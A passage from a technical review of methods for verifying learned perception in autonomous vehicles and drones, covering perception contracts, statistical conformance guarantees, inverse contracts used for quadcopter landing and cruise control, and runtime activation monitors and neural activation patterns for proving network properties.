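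A continuous version of the one-dimensional car shows how the size of the errors relates to the size of the target set. Let the offset d change at the rate −k·e, where e is the estimate and k is a positive constant, and let V = d²/2. Then V changes at the rate −k·d·e. If the error is at most r and d is larger than r, then e is positive and V decreases. If d is smaller than r, e may have the wrong sign and V may increase. A contract with a radius of 2 m therefore proves that the car gets within 2 m of the centre. If some lighting conditions raise the radius to 5 m, the proof fails for a target set of 3.6 m, and those conditions must be excluded.

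The algorithm, DaReLPC, learns contracts as before but checks them differently. It divides the state space into small cells and calculates an upper limit on the rate of change of V in each cell with CROWN, a tool originally designed for neural networks. CROWN encloses each nonlinear function between two linear ones and carries these limits through the whole calculation. The contract passes if the upper limit is negative in every cell outside the target set. Otherwise, the algorithm shrinks the environment, even though the aircraft may be stable and the linear enclosures too loose to show it. This check doesn't need a tube, so the result isn't tied to a small box of starting states. It holds as long as the aircraft stays in the region that the cells cover.

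For the landing system, Li and colleagues used a new aircraft model in which the camera supplies only the position and on-board sensors measure roll, pitch and heading. Their Lyapunov function is

V = ½(x² + y² + z²) + 5(1 − cos φ) + 5(1 − cos θ) + 5(1 − cos ψ)

where x, y and z are the distances from the planned position in metres and φ, θ and ψ are the errors in roll, pitch and heading. The target set contains all states with V ≤ 6.48. This keeps the aircraft within 3.6 m of its planned position, because ½ · 3.6² = 6.48.

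But the target set hardly limits the orientation. An aircraft exactly at its planned position could have a heading error of 107° and still be in the set, since 5(1 − cos 107°) is about 6.46. An actual landing would need separate limits on the angles.

The condition also doesn't ensure that the aircraft reaches the target set during the approach. Li and colleagues set W to 0.001 outside the target set, so the condition is met even if V falls by only 0.001 per second. At that rate, an aircraft that starts 10 m off its path, where V is 50, could take 12 hours to reach the target set, but the approach lasts less than four minutes. The controller probably corrects such an offset much faster, but the theorem guarantees only that the aircraft would get there eventually. DaRePC's tube was more informative about timing because it showed where the aircraft would be at each moment of the approach.

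Li and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images. The first came from the Gazebo simulator, with the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as in 2023. The second consisted of Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with light at 60% to 100% of its normal level and snow levels from 0 to 0.4. On both sets, the algorithm found a contract and a range of conditions in which it could establish stability.

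The safe ranges were not convex, so a condition halfway between two safe ones may be unsafe. Testing only the extremes of light and snow could therefore miss a dangerous combination in between. The Google Earth images show real airports rather than a modelled runway, so they are a more demanding test of the key-point network. But they were not taken from a landing aircraft, and the light and snow in them were artificial.

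### Conformance everywhere and conformance on average

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported in January 2024 that Mitra's team had proved the safety of landing systems for autonomous aircraft. According to the article, the company Sierra Nevada was testing the approach while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft. Mitra described the result more carefully, saying the team could give "a statistical guarantee" about whether, and to what degree, a given network would stay within the bounds.

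By definition, a Lyapunov perception contract must contain the estimate for every state and every environment in the set, but the learning step targets a share p below 100%. Li and colleagues first prove that the contract reaches this share with probability 1 − δ, and then that the output of DaReLPC is a Lyapunov perception contract. The second result doesn't follow from the first unless we also assume conformance everywhere.

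Even if the target were raised to 100%, the next image could still produce a larger error than any in the sample. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) keeps the strict definition but notes that engineers check it empirically.

An average can also hide where the failures are. Conformance would average 92.4% if the perception module reached 99.3% in nine tenths of the lighting conditions and only 30% in the rest, where most of the estimates an aircraft received would fall outside the contract. The 2023 researchers mapped conformance across the lighting conditions, which helps, but failures could still be concentrated at one point in the approach.

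A safety claim depends more on the share of flights in which every estimate conforms than on the share of individual estimates that conform. If the model of the dynamics is correct, every fully conforming flight is safe, so the probability of a safe flight is at least the probability of a fully conforming one. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of flights conform throughout, engineers would need 299 independent simulated flights without a violation. At least one of the 30 simulated landings had a violation, and because the average was 14 violations per landing, many other landings may have had them too.

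### Fitting and testing on the same sample

Even the statistical claim about the average has a flaw. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a contract that is fixed before the sample is drawn, because each sampled estimate is then an independent test that the contract passes with the same unknown probability. But DaRePC and DaReLPC choose the contract to fit the sample and then measure conformance on that same sample.

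The contract for the one-dimensional car that contained only the five pairs in the data is an extreme case, with a conformance of 100% on those pairs and practically zero on new ones. The same would be true of a contract that memorised a million pairs. Quantile regression is less extreme, but with a target of 91% it places about 91% of the distances inside the radius whether the network is good or bad. The 92.4% for the landing system and the 72.4% for the drone therefore mostly reflect the targets of 91% and 72% that the researchers set.

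Repeated refinement adds to the problem. As Li and colleagues present the algorithm, every round draws a new sample, learns a contract and stops if the contract passes the safety check. Suppose the radius that really contains 91% of the errors is 2.0 m. By chance, one sample may give 1.9 m and another 2.1 m. The smaller radius is more likely to pass, so the loop tends to stop on a sample that understates the errors. In the 2023 test with 80,000 samples, the researchers instead reused the remaining data after each removal. This creates a further bias, because they had already used those data to choose which environments to remove.

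The resulting error is probably small for the landing system. The contract has too few adjustable coefficients to memorise 40,000 samples, and conformance rose on new flights. But the stated confidence of 99.9% is unproven.

A held-out set would solve this problem. Engineers would draw a new sample after the last round, once the contract and the environments are fixed, and use it only to measure conformance. Hoeffding's inequality would then apply as stated. With about 34,500 new samples and a measured conformance of 92.4%, the true conformance would be at least 91.4%, with 99.9% confidence. A bound that holds for all contracts of the chosen shape at once would need no new data, but its margin would be wider.

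The 30 simulated landings come close to being such a set, since they took place after the contract was final. But successive estimates resemble each other, as in the lane-keeping traces, so the 30,000 estimates amount to only 30 independent tests. If we apply Hoeffding's inequality to the conformance of each landing, the margin at 90% confidence is about 20 percentage points, so the measured conformance of 98.6% guarantees only 79%. Treating all the estimates as independent would wrongly raise the guarantee to 98%.

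Conformal prediction fits the centre on one set of data and takes the radius from another. If the second set contains 999 errors, for example, the 900th smallest is a radius that will contain the next error with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the error comes from the same source. Geng, Waite and colleagues combine this technique with reachability analysis, according to the University of Florida's *New preprint* (2025). *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* has a separate validation step, and reports the probability that the model fits the new environment and the probability that a run is safe if it does.

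A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate of average conformance, but it can't show that perception conforms to the contract everywhere. Even if the sample is poor, the theorems still establish correctness for every state in the starting set and every sequence of permitted errors, including sequences that no simulation has produced.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, criticise contract methods for giving "probabilistic and non-compositional" guarantees. "Probabilistic" is a fair description of conformance, but not of correctness. They instead derive the error bound from geometry. For a flat object of known shape, such as a runway marking, they calculate the ideal black-and-white image from any camera position and use this to train a network with a certified limit on its error. The limit also applies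 to images outside the training data.

The certificate itself holds only if the whole marking is visible, camera positions that are far apart produce different images, and the real image differs from the ideal one by no more than a limited amount of pixel noise. Glare that hides the key points of a runway would probably exceed that limit. Santa Cruz and colleagues thus make an assumption about the images instead of assuming that the network's errors stay within a contract. Engineers would still have to find out in which light the new assumption holds.

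## Drone landing, braking and cruise control: acting on learned perception errors

Restricting the operational design domain doesn't help a car that runs into fog halfway through a journey, because the car still has to act on the estimates it gets. Engineers can check estimates against a perception contract on a test track, but the controller can't do this on the road, where the ground truth is unknown. To allow for errors, engineers can choose the controller's settings in advance so that it tolerates the errors they expect, or the controller can compute at each step which true states could have produced the estimate.

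### From an estimate back to the true state

A contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of allowed estimates. The inverse map reads the contract in the other direction:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) }

This set, called the preimage of y, contains every state for which the contract allows the estimate y. If the perception module conforms to the contract, the preimage always contains the true state. Suppose the module outputs y in state x. Conformance means that y is in M(x), so x is in M⁻¹(y) by definition. This holds even for a contract that is too loose to keep the system safe, because the argument requires only conformance.

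Suppose the one-dimensional car receives an estimate of 0.9 m. The invariant limits the true offset to between −1 and 1, and the contract narrows it further:

| Contract | Possible true offsets |
|---|---|
| Error at most 0.2 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Error at most 1 | −0.1 to 1 |
| Error at most 2 − \|d\| | −0.55 to 1 |

All three contracts are correct, but a contract must also be tight to be useful during operation. The last contract is the easiest for a network to satisfy, but its preimage covers more than three quarters of the lane, so the estimate gives the controller little information.

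### Why the sampling of states matters

A state belongs to the preimage whether it is common or rare. A network that learns from data to predict the true state from the estimate learns something different, namely how probable each state is. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

Here p(y | x) is how often the perception module outputs y in state x. The other factor, p(x), is the share of the training data that comes from state x, which depends on how the engineers collected the data.

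For example, suppose the module outputs 0.5 m for 10% of images from the lane centre and for 50% of images from the left edge. If the data contain equally many images from both places, a car that receives an estimate of 0.5 m has an 83% probability of being at the edge. If 99 of every 100 images come from the centre, the probability is only 4.8%, although the module hasn't changed. A set meant to contain the true state 95% of the time can then leave out the edge and still meet that target, but it would be wrong every time a car at the edge received this estimate.

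*Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives the same effect for networks that estimate a number from an image. Such a network gives too little weight to values that are rare in its training data, such as children's ages when most of the photographs show adults. Researchers who fit simulators to observations also know this problem. *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2019) explains that a model that predicts parameters from observations needs a correction for how the training parameters were sampled, whereas a model that predicts observations from parameters does not.

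A contract that maps states to estimates is therefore less sensitive to how the states are sampled, as long as each state has enough data. It still depends on how often the images show fog.

The controller also influences which states occur. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) describes a simulated robot whose obstacle detector had been calibrated on a fixed sample of states. After one weight in the route planner was changed, the robot visited states less like the sample, and the rate of missed detections rose from 54% to 64%. Collisions nevertheless fell from 14% to 2%, so the effect on safety is hard to predict.

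### Redesigning the controller from failed runs

Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, changed the controller before the car drove, so they didn't need an inverse map. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Find controller settings that keep a simple model of the car safe, at first on the assumption that perception is perfect.
2. Run this controller with the real perception module in a detailed simulator, and search for runs that end unsafely.
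3. Group the pairs of true state and estimate from the failed runs into clusters, and fit an upper and a lower linear limit to the errors in each cluster.
4. Find settings that keep the simple model safe for all errors within these limits, and test again.

In the lane-keeping case, a camera supplies an estimate d′ of the car's distance from the lane centre, while other sensors measure the heading θ accurately. The steering command is p₁θ + p₂d′. The car must stay within 1 m of the centre and settle to within 0.3 m in four seconds. With the initial settings p₁ = −0.5 and p₂ = −0.8, the search found failures that random tests had missed. After learning from 11 failed runs, the method changed the settings to p₁ = −3.93 and p₂ = −0.63, and the search found no more failures.

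The ratio of the two settings explains the improvement. The car stops turning when p₁θ + p₂d′ = 0. If the perception module persistently places a centred car 0.5 m to one side, the first settings turn the car until it points 46° away from the road's direction, while the final settings turn it by less than 5°. The controller now relies mainly on the accurate heading and corrects the distance slowly.

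The second case is a car that has to brake for traffic cones without being hit by the car behind it. A neural network draws boxes around the cones, and the size of the boxes gives the estimated distance. While this estimate is above a threshold p₁, the controller slows the car to a moderate speed p₂, regardless of the estimate's exact value. Below the threshold, it brakes just hard enough to stop in the estimated distance.

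The first settings were a threshold of 25 m and a speed of 7.02 m/s. In the failed runs, the network estimated that distant cones were within 25 m, so the car braked sharply and the car behind hit it. In the next round, the few remaining failures all involved a broken-down car of nearly the same colour as the cones. The final threshold was 16.5 m, with a speed of 7.6 m/s. From that speed, the car needs 11.6 m to stop at its maximum braking of 2.5 m/s², so it can wait to brake until the estimates are more reliable. The error model, which used 40 failed runs, also showed that the network could miss the cones entirely beyond 35.2 m.

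In a poster on the work, Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia report that lane keeping succeeded in the fifth round and braking in the third. The method needs few rounds because it studies perception errors only where they cause failures. It optimistically assumes that the error is zero in all states outside the clusters. New settings may take the car into such states, where only the next search can find errors. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that failures may exist even if a search finds none.

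### A quadcopter that takes a second look

The settings that Ghosh and colleagues found are the same for every image. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, instead trained a network to output a separate set of possible true values for each estimate. They called the network an inverse perception contract and used it to land a real quadcopter on a pad whose position the quadcopter estimated with a camera.

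The perception module was conventional software that recognised a printed marker on the pad. An external motion-capture system measured the quadcopter's position. Most of the error occurred because the two measurements weren't synchronised, so the quadcopter combined an old image with a newer position as it moved.

The network receives the quadcopter's state and the estimate, and outputs the centre c and the shape matrix C of an ellipsoid. A position y is inside the ellipsoid if g = ‖C(y − c)‖ is at most 1. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over the data:

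- **Containment:** max(0, (g − 1)/α + 1), where y is the pad's true position. This is zero only if the true position is inside the ellipsoid by a margin that depends on the constant α, and it grows as the position moves outwards.
- **Size:** −λ · log |CᵀC|. Up to a constant, this is 2λ times the logarithm of the ellipsoid's volume, so larger ellipsoids cost more. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

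Without the size term, the network could output an ellipsoid that filled the whole room, which would always contain the pad but would be useless for landing.

Sun and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 measurements from planned flights. On new flights, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements. A single miss in the stated sample of about 300 would be 0.33%, so the figure doesn't quite fit, but misses were evidently rare.

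They also proved an upper limit on the true error rate, but it is of little use here. One of its terms is 12(L/α)√(p/N), where p is the number of adjustable parameters, N is the number of samples and L measures how strongly g responds to parameter changes. The network has roughly 10,900 parameters, so this term exceeds 100% unless L/α is below about 0.06. The proof also assumes independent samples, but successive measurements on a flight resemble each other.

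To land safely, the quadcopter has to switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm long, 10 cm wide and 5 cm high around the pad's position. If the ellipsoid fits into such a box, the quadcopter flies to the top of the ellipsoid, above its centre, and switches off its motors. This point is inside the box around the pad as long as the ellipsoid contains the pad's true position. If the ellipsoid is too large, the quadcopter flies towards the ellipsoid's centre, stops at the surface and measures again.

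With the learned ellipsoids, all ten landings at random pad positions were safe. With a tiny fixed ellipsoid around each estimate, nine of ten failed. But the tiny ellipsoid always passed the size test, so the quadcopter never took a second measurement. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the learned ellipsoids from the benefit of measuring again at closer range. Ten successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The procedure also isn't guaranteed to end, because a new measurement may be no more accurate than the last.

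A controller can also plan its actions to get better measurements. In a *VISION-SLS* (2026) simulation, a car steers around an area where an obstruction blocks most of the camera's view, because its learned error model predicts large errors there.

### Cruise control and the riskiest state

A car following another vehicle can't always stop and look again. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra instead have the controller act as if the riskiest of the possible states were the true one. The main result also appears in Miao's master's thesis, *Safe Autonomy* (2024).

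In the CARLA driving simulator, the car has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. LaneNet detects the lane, and YOLO, a network that finds objects in images, detects the vehicle. Together with a depth camera, they estimate the car's heading, its distance from the lane centre and its distance to the other vehicle.

The inverse map is a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The program draws the weights several times and collects the predictions into a set of possible states. The spread of these predictions mainly reflects uncertainty about the weights rather than the range of states that lead to one estimate. With more data, this uncertainty can fall and the set can shrink, even if fog still makes very different distances look alike.

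The training data consisted of 5,000 pairs from three hours of driving with a safe controller, in 20 kinds of weather. A safe controller rarely brings the car close to a collision or to the edge of the lane, so the data probably contained few of the states that the inverse map most needs to include.

At each step, the program removes the states outside the invariant from the set and picks the one with the highest risk. The controller then receives the values that a perfect perception module would output in that state. The proof that this preserves the invariant has three steps:

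1. If perception conforms to the contract, the set contains the true state, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one.
2. The controller is safe under perfect perception, so its command preserves the invariant in the chosen state.
3. Any command that preserves the invariant in a riskier state also preserves it in a less risky one, so the command is safe in the true state too.

The third step is an assumption about the risk function. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) makes a similar assumption and promises cautious results only if safety follows such an order. The assumption is reasonable for the distance to the vehicle ahead, since braking that suffices at 10 m also suffices at 20 m. It can fail for the position in the lane. If risk is the distance from the centre, the one-dimensional car is at greater risk at d = 1 than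 at d = −0.9, but a command that moves it 0.5 m to the right is safe at d = 1 and takes it out of the lane from d = −0.9. The assumption is more plausible when all the possible states lie on the same side of the centre. Even for braking, it ignores the car behind, which caused the failures in the cone scenario.

The risk function in the experiments was apparently

J = max( 0.2/|π/2 − θ|, 0.4/|L/2 − d|, 0.4/|D − W| )

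where θ is the heading, d the distance from the lane centre, D the distance to the vehicle ahead, L the lane width and W the length of a vehicle. Miao, Darir and Mitra chose the weights by trial. If the distances are in metres and the lane is 3.5 m wide, the lane term is never below 0.23. The term for the vehicle ahead exceeds this only when D is within 1.75 m of the collision limit. At larger distances the choice of the riskiest state would depend on the lane position and the heading, and the controller would not necessarily assume the shortest distance to the vehicle ahead.

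### Thirty-three of 45 scenarios recovered

Miao, Darir and Mitra tested 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real perception module. The other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of these 45 (73%) safe and kept the original nine safe.

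| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Recovered | Still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 | 0 |

In the logs of the 12 remaining failures, the learned set did not always contain the true state. This violates the conformance assumption, so the proof doesn't apply. Miao, Darir and Mitra add that any method that learns the set from data would have the same problem.

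Their account is probably correct but incomplete. The proof doesn't cover the failed runs because the set sometimes missed the true state, but the runs that recovered probably had misses too. On held-out data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so a run with 100 estimates would have about nine misses on average. Whether a miss led to a failure seems to have depended on the controller, since all three controllers used the same perception module and inverse map. Seven of the 12 failures also occurred on the road that curves to the left.

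The recovered runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception (range 1.0% to 5.2%), so the correction didn't keep the car safe by stopping it. The average excludes the 12 failed scenarios, and finishing time doesn't measure abrupt steering, which occurred at least once when the road's curvature increased.

In clear weather, the corrected car was 2.6% slower than with perfect perception, almost the same slowdown as in rain and fog. The inverse map receives only the estimate, so it returns the same set for a clear image and a foggy one if both lead to the same estimate. A set that widened in fog would probably slow the car more there than in clear weather.

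### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

A set that is too wide can block a safe path. Du, Kim and Lyu (2026) found in *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* that a single ellipsoid around two pieces of furniture may also cover the gap between them, forcing the robot to detour. They replaced it with a union of several smaller ellipsoids. In simulated rooms with two sofas, the robot then reached its goal without a collision in 90% of runs, up from 74%. With a sofa and a chair, the rate rose from 76% to 88%. When they removed the penalty for covering empty space, the set contained every point of the obstacle but covered about ten times the area.

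A set that is too narrow gives false confidence. Sun and colleagues showed this by making the camera lag further behind the motion-capture system than it had during training. They did so by enlarging the camera's image buffer:

| Buffer size | 1 (as in training) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid misses the true position | 0.19% | 0.93% | 2.05% | 4.07% | 11.05% |

The network had no information about the lag, so it couldn't enlarge the ellipsoids to compensate.

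*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) calculates the error margin from the sensor reading, so the margin can grow when the reading is unlike the training data. It builds on *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), whose controller looks for a command that is safe for every state within an error bound. The controller doesn't need to rank states by risk, but such a command may not exist.

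Yun and Azizan multiplied a score for the unfamiliarity of the reading by the largest ratio of error to score in a filtered sample of familiar data. They compared two ways of computing the score. One measures the disagreement among several networks, and the other compares the reading with a compressed summary of one network's training data. Their simulated model car had learned to locate small round obstacles with a laser scanner and then met large squares, triangles and stars, in 1,000 runs per method:

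| Error margin | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| From the training summary | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| From disagreement among networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Both margins prevented collisions, but the wider one left the car stuck in two thirds of the runs. The narrower margin contained the true distance only 20.6% of the time and the true angle 54.4% of the time. With this margin, the car was safe in practice without meeting the condition a proof would need, presumably because many of the errors outside the margin were harmless.

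In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot with a camera faced a washed-out scene that resembled dense fog. It collided in 97 of 100 runs without a margin and in none with either margin. But the robot had no goal to reach, so one that never moved would have scored just as well.

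## Highway images and digit recognition: specifications over a network's own neurons

A car on an ordinary road can't compare an estimate with the ground truth, but it can always read the values inside its own network. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used these values to specify a network that Audi had developed. The network takes a camera image and outputs an orientation and the next waypoint, the point the car should head for. They aimed to prove statements such as "when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far to the left".

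No formula over pixels defines a right-hand bend, and a network that reads millions of pixels is too large for a verifier. Cheng and colleagues address both problems by splitting the network near its output. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, called the activations of its neurons. The last few layers are small enough for an exact proof that starts from activations instead of pixels.

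### Recorded ranges and an alarm

The method has three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the smallest and largest activation of each neuron in a late layer.
2. Prove that no combination of activations within these ranges leads to the forbidden output.
3. While the car drives, check the activations for every image and raise an alarm if any of them falls outside its range.

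For example, if a neuron's activations on the training images lie between −0.1 and 0.6, the proof covers that range and the monitor raises an alarm when an activation falls outside it. The proof then applies to every image that raises no alarm, regardless of how the earlier layers computed the activations.

One can also calculate ranges that hold for all conceivable images, which would make the monitor unnecessary. But a proof attempt that starts from all these images always ends in counterexamples, such as images without any texture, which experts dismiss as unrealistic.

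Even the recorded ranges can be too loose, because they allow combinations of activations that never occur together. Suppose two activations, a and b, each vary from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, and the output is a − b. The ranges alone allow outputs from −1 to 1. Recording the range of a − b as well limits the output to between −0.1 and 0.1. Cheng and colleagues often needed this refinement and recorded the differences between the activations of neighbouring neurons.

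### A small network that recognises a bend

The condition "the road bends right" still needs a definition. People label images by whether they show such a bend, and a second, small network, which Cheng and colleagues call an input property characteriser, learns to predict the label from the late-layer activations. The verifier then searches the recorded ranges for activations that the characteriser classifies as a right-hand bend and that make the main network suggest steering far left. If there are none, the property holds for every image that the characteriser classifies as a right-hand bend.

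If the characteriser mistakes a straight road for a bend, the proof has to cover more activations than necessary, which makes it harder to complete but does not weaken the guarantee. If the characteriser misses a real bend, the proof leaves that image out. Cheng and colleagues therefore give the guarantee a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a bend and the characteriser misses it. They also require that the network gave safe outputs for any bends the characteriser missed in the training data.

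This guarantee can seem stronger than it is, because γ is a share of all images. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses 10 of them. Then γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, although the proof leaves out 20% of the images that show a right-hand bend.

The bends that the characteriser misses may also be the most dangerous ones, because it reads the same activations as the final layers of the main network. If glare makes a right-hand bend produce the activations typical of a left-hand one, the main network will probably suggest steering left, and the characteriser will probably detect no right-hand bend. The proof remains formally valid but doesn't cover this image. A separate network that read the image itself would be less likely to share the main network's errors, but the verifier would then have to analyse both networks from the pixels onwards. *Neuro-Symbolic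 Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) generalises the characteriser to "specification networks" that stand in for conditions nobody can write down.

Neurons reveal some of these conditions much better than others. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a related technique that uses decision trees to extract rules from neurons. For TaxiNet, the taxiing network, the best rule for "position: right" found 95% of the matching test images, and 92% of the images it selected were correct. The rule for "position: on" found 46%, and only 13.5% of its selections were correct. In a network that detects objects in street scenes, the rule for "pedestrian present" found 35% of the matching images, so a proof based on it would leave out about two thirds of the images with pedestrians. These figures are for single rules. In *Ensembles-based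 Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026), combining rules raised the share found by 26 percentage points on handwritten digits and 31 on tissue images, while precision fell by less than a point.

Cheng and colleagues tested their method on images from a section of the German A9 motorway, taken in varying weather and from different lanes. Under the assumptions above, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight, and suspected that the cause was the network itself. For some conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the characteriser did little better than chance. They attribute this to late layers discarding information that the output doesn't need. An earlier layer would probably retain more of it, but the verifier would then have to analyse more of the network.

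### Updating the ranges after an alarm

Two follow-up papers from 2020 dealt with what happens after the ranges are recorded. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) used a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera. Whenever an image produced activations outside the ranges, they widened the ranges and had to prove the property again.

To save time, they reused the old proof, which contains limits on the activations in every layer. If the wider ranges still produce values within the old limits at some later layer, the rest of the proof holds. In one of their examples, two inputs vary from −1 to 1, and the old proof's limit for one second-layer neuron is 12. When the inputs may rise to 1.1, an exact calculation gives a maximum of 6.2, so the old proof still holds. A quicker calculation gives a limit of 12.4, which is too high to show this, because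 it treats two first-layer neurons as reaching their maximum together, although one does so when the first input is high and the other when it is low.

On the model car, checking the wider ranges took between 0.16% and 5.3% of the original time. After the network was trained further, the check took 4% to 38%, with its parts running in parallel. This partly answers how to carry proofs over to a new version of a network, although the early, image-processing layers had to stay unchanged. The new proof shows that outputs stay within the permitted limits, but not that the output for the image that raised the alarm was correct.

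Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, aimed to reduce false alarms, which slight changes in daylight can cause. For each training image, the new monitor also accepts all activations that could result from changes up to a chosen size, so no image that close to a training image can raise an alarm. On a laboratory track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. At ten images per second, false alarms would occur every 80 seconds on average instead of every 16, which would still be too often for a car that brakes at each one. Some other monitors raised no false alarms, but they also raised hardly any genuine ones.

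### Patterns of active and inactive neurons

A simpler method records only whether each neuron is active, meaning its value is positive. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) used these records to raise alarms. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) turned them into specifications for networks that classify images.

A neural activation pattern consists of two separate sets of neurons, A and D. An image follows the pattern if it activates every neuron in A and none in D. The other neurons may be in either state. To find a pattern for a class, the algorithm counts how many of the class's training images activate each neuron. It puts a neuron in A if at least a fraction δ of these images activate it, and in D if at most a fraction 1 − δ do, where δ is a threshold. A verifier then tries to prove that the network assigns this class to every image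 that follows the pattern.

Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six neurons that separates ten green points from ten red ones. Here + means active, − inactive and * either:

| Class | States of the six neurons | Points | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | + − − + − + | 8 | + * − + − + |
| | + + − + − + | 2 | |
| Red | + + − − + − | 7 | * + − − + * |
| | − + − − + − | 2 | |
| | + + − − + + | 1 | |

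No point can follow both patterns, because the fourth neuron must be active for green and inactive for red. The patterns also cover points that were not in the data, and the regions they cover need not be boxes or balls.

The main test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a network with four layers of 256 neurons. The choice of δ determines how many of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1 follow its pattern:

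| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, each condition can exclude up to 1% of the training images, and with hundreds of conditions these exclusions add up. The verifier Marabou proved that the network labels every possible image that follows the δ = 0.99 pattern as 1. The pattern for δ = 1 was too loose, and Marabou found misclassified images that followed it.

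Regions around single training images covered none of the test images. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 whose nearest training image differs from it by 0.53 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing each pixel of that training image by at most 0.2 can make the network classify it as an 8. Any region around the training image that a verifier can prove safe is therefore too small to contain the test image.

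The 84% coverage is the highest for any digit; at the same threshold, the others ranged from 71% to 82%. The proof also concerns the label the network assigns, which may be wrong. Geng and colleagues show test images labeled 6, 7 and 9 that follow the loosest pattern for a 1, and argue that a person would also read them as a 1. If so, the labels in the data are wrong, but the proof cannot determine whether they are.

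### Smaller patterns

Every neuron in a pattern excludes some images, but many neurons are unnecessary for the proof. Geng, Wang and colleagues removed these neurons in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024). Their basic algorithm drops one neuron at a time, calls the verifier, and restores the neuron if the proof fails. Perceptor instead starts with a contract that allows everything and narrows it.

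Since each call is expensive, they also tried dropping random groups of neurons. A third method attacks the network with slightly altered images that it misclassifies, and keeps the neurons whose states in these images conflict with the pattern. The results for the digit 0 were:

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Calls to the verifier | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
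| One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Altered images | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

For the digit 1, coverage rose from 70% to 99%. The starting figure is below the 84% reported in 2023, so the gain over that earlier result is smaller than the gain shown in the 2024 paper's table. The 2024 paper also accepts patterns proved only within a set distance of a reference image, and its coverage figures don't separate these from patterns proved for all images.

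The smaller pattern for a 0 describes a region of images roughly 100 million times larger by estimated volume. Much of this region is probably images that show no digit, since the network has to assign a label even to noise. A larger region helps cover unseen digits but makes the pattern less useful as a definition of a 0 or as an alarm.

Later work produced much shorter rules. *Prophecy*, a tool by Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), learns decision trees over activations and passes the rules to Marabou. A rule with 12 conditions for the digit 5 covered 78% of the test images, and Marabou proved it within the ranges recorded from matching training images in 15 seconds. However, the conditions concern the network's ten output values, so the rule largely restates how the network chooses a label. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced the approach, described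 rules as uninteresting if they came from layers too close to the output. A rule for the digit 2 in an earlier layer covered only 18% of the test images. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine possible wrong labels and run out of time on the other three.

Large networks are still hard to verify. The 2024 paper also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, using 8,192 of its neurons, but no verifier could check them. Gopinath and colleagues extracted rules from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to predict when it would confuse cars and trucks. When the best rule predicted an error on a new image, it was right only 36% of the time. Verification is NP-hard in general, so the time it takes can rise steeply as networks grow, although *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports rapid progress. *NNV3* (Johnson, 2026) presents a verifier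 with a probabilistic mode for problems that are too hard for an exact proof, but this mode provides only the kind of statistical assurance that proofs were meant to replace.

### From the output to the closed loop

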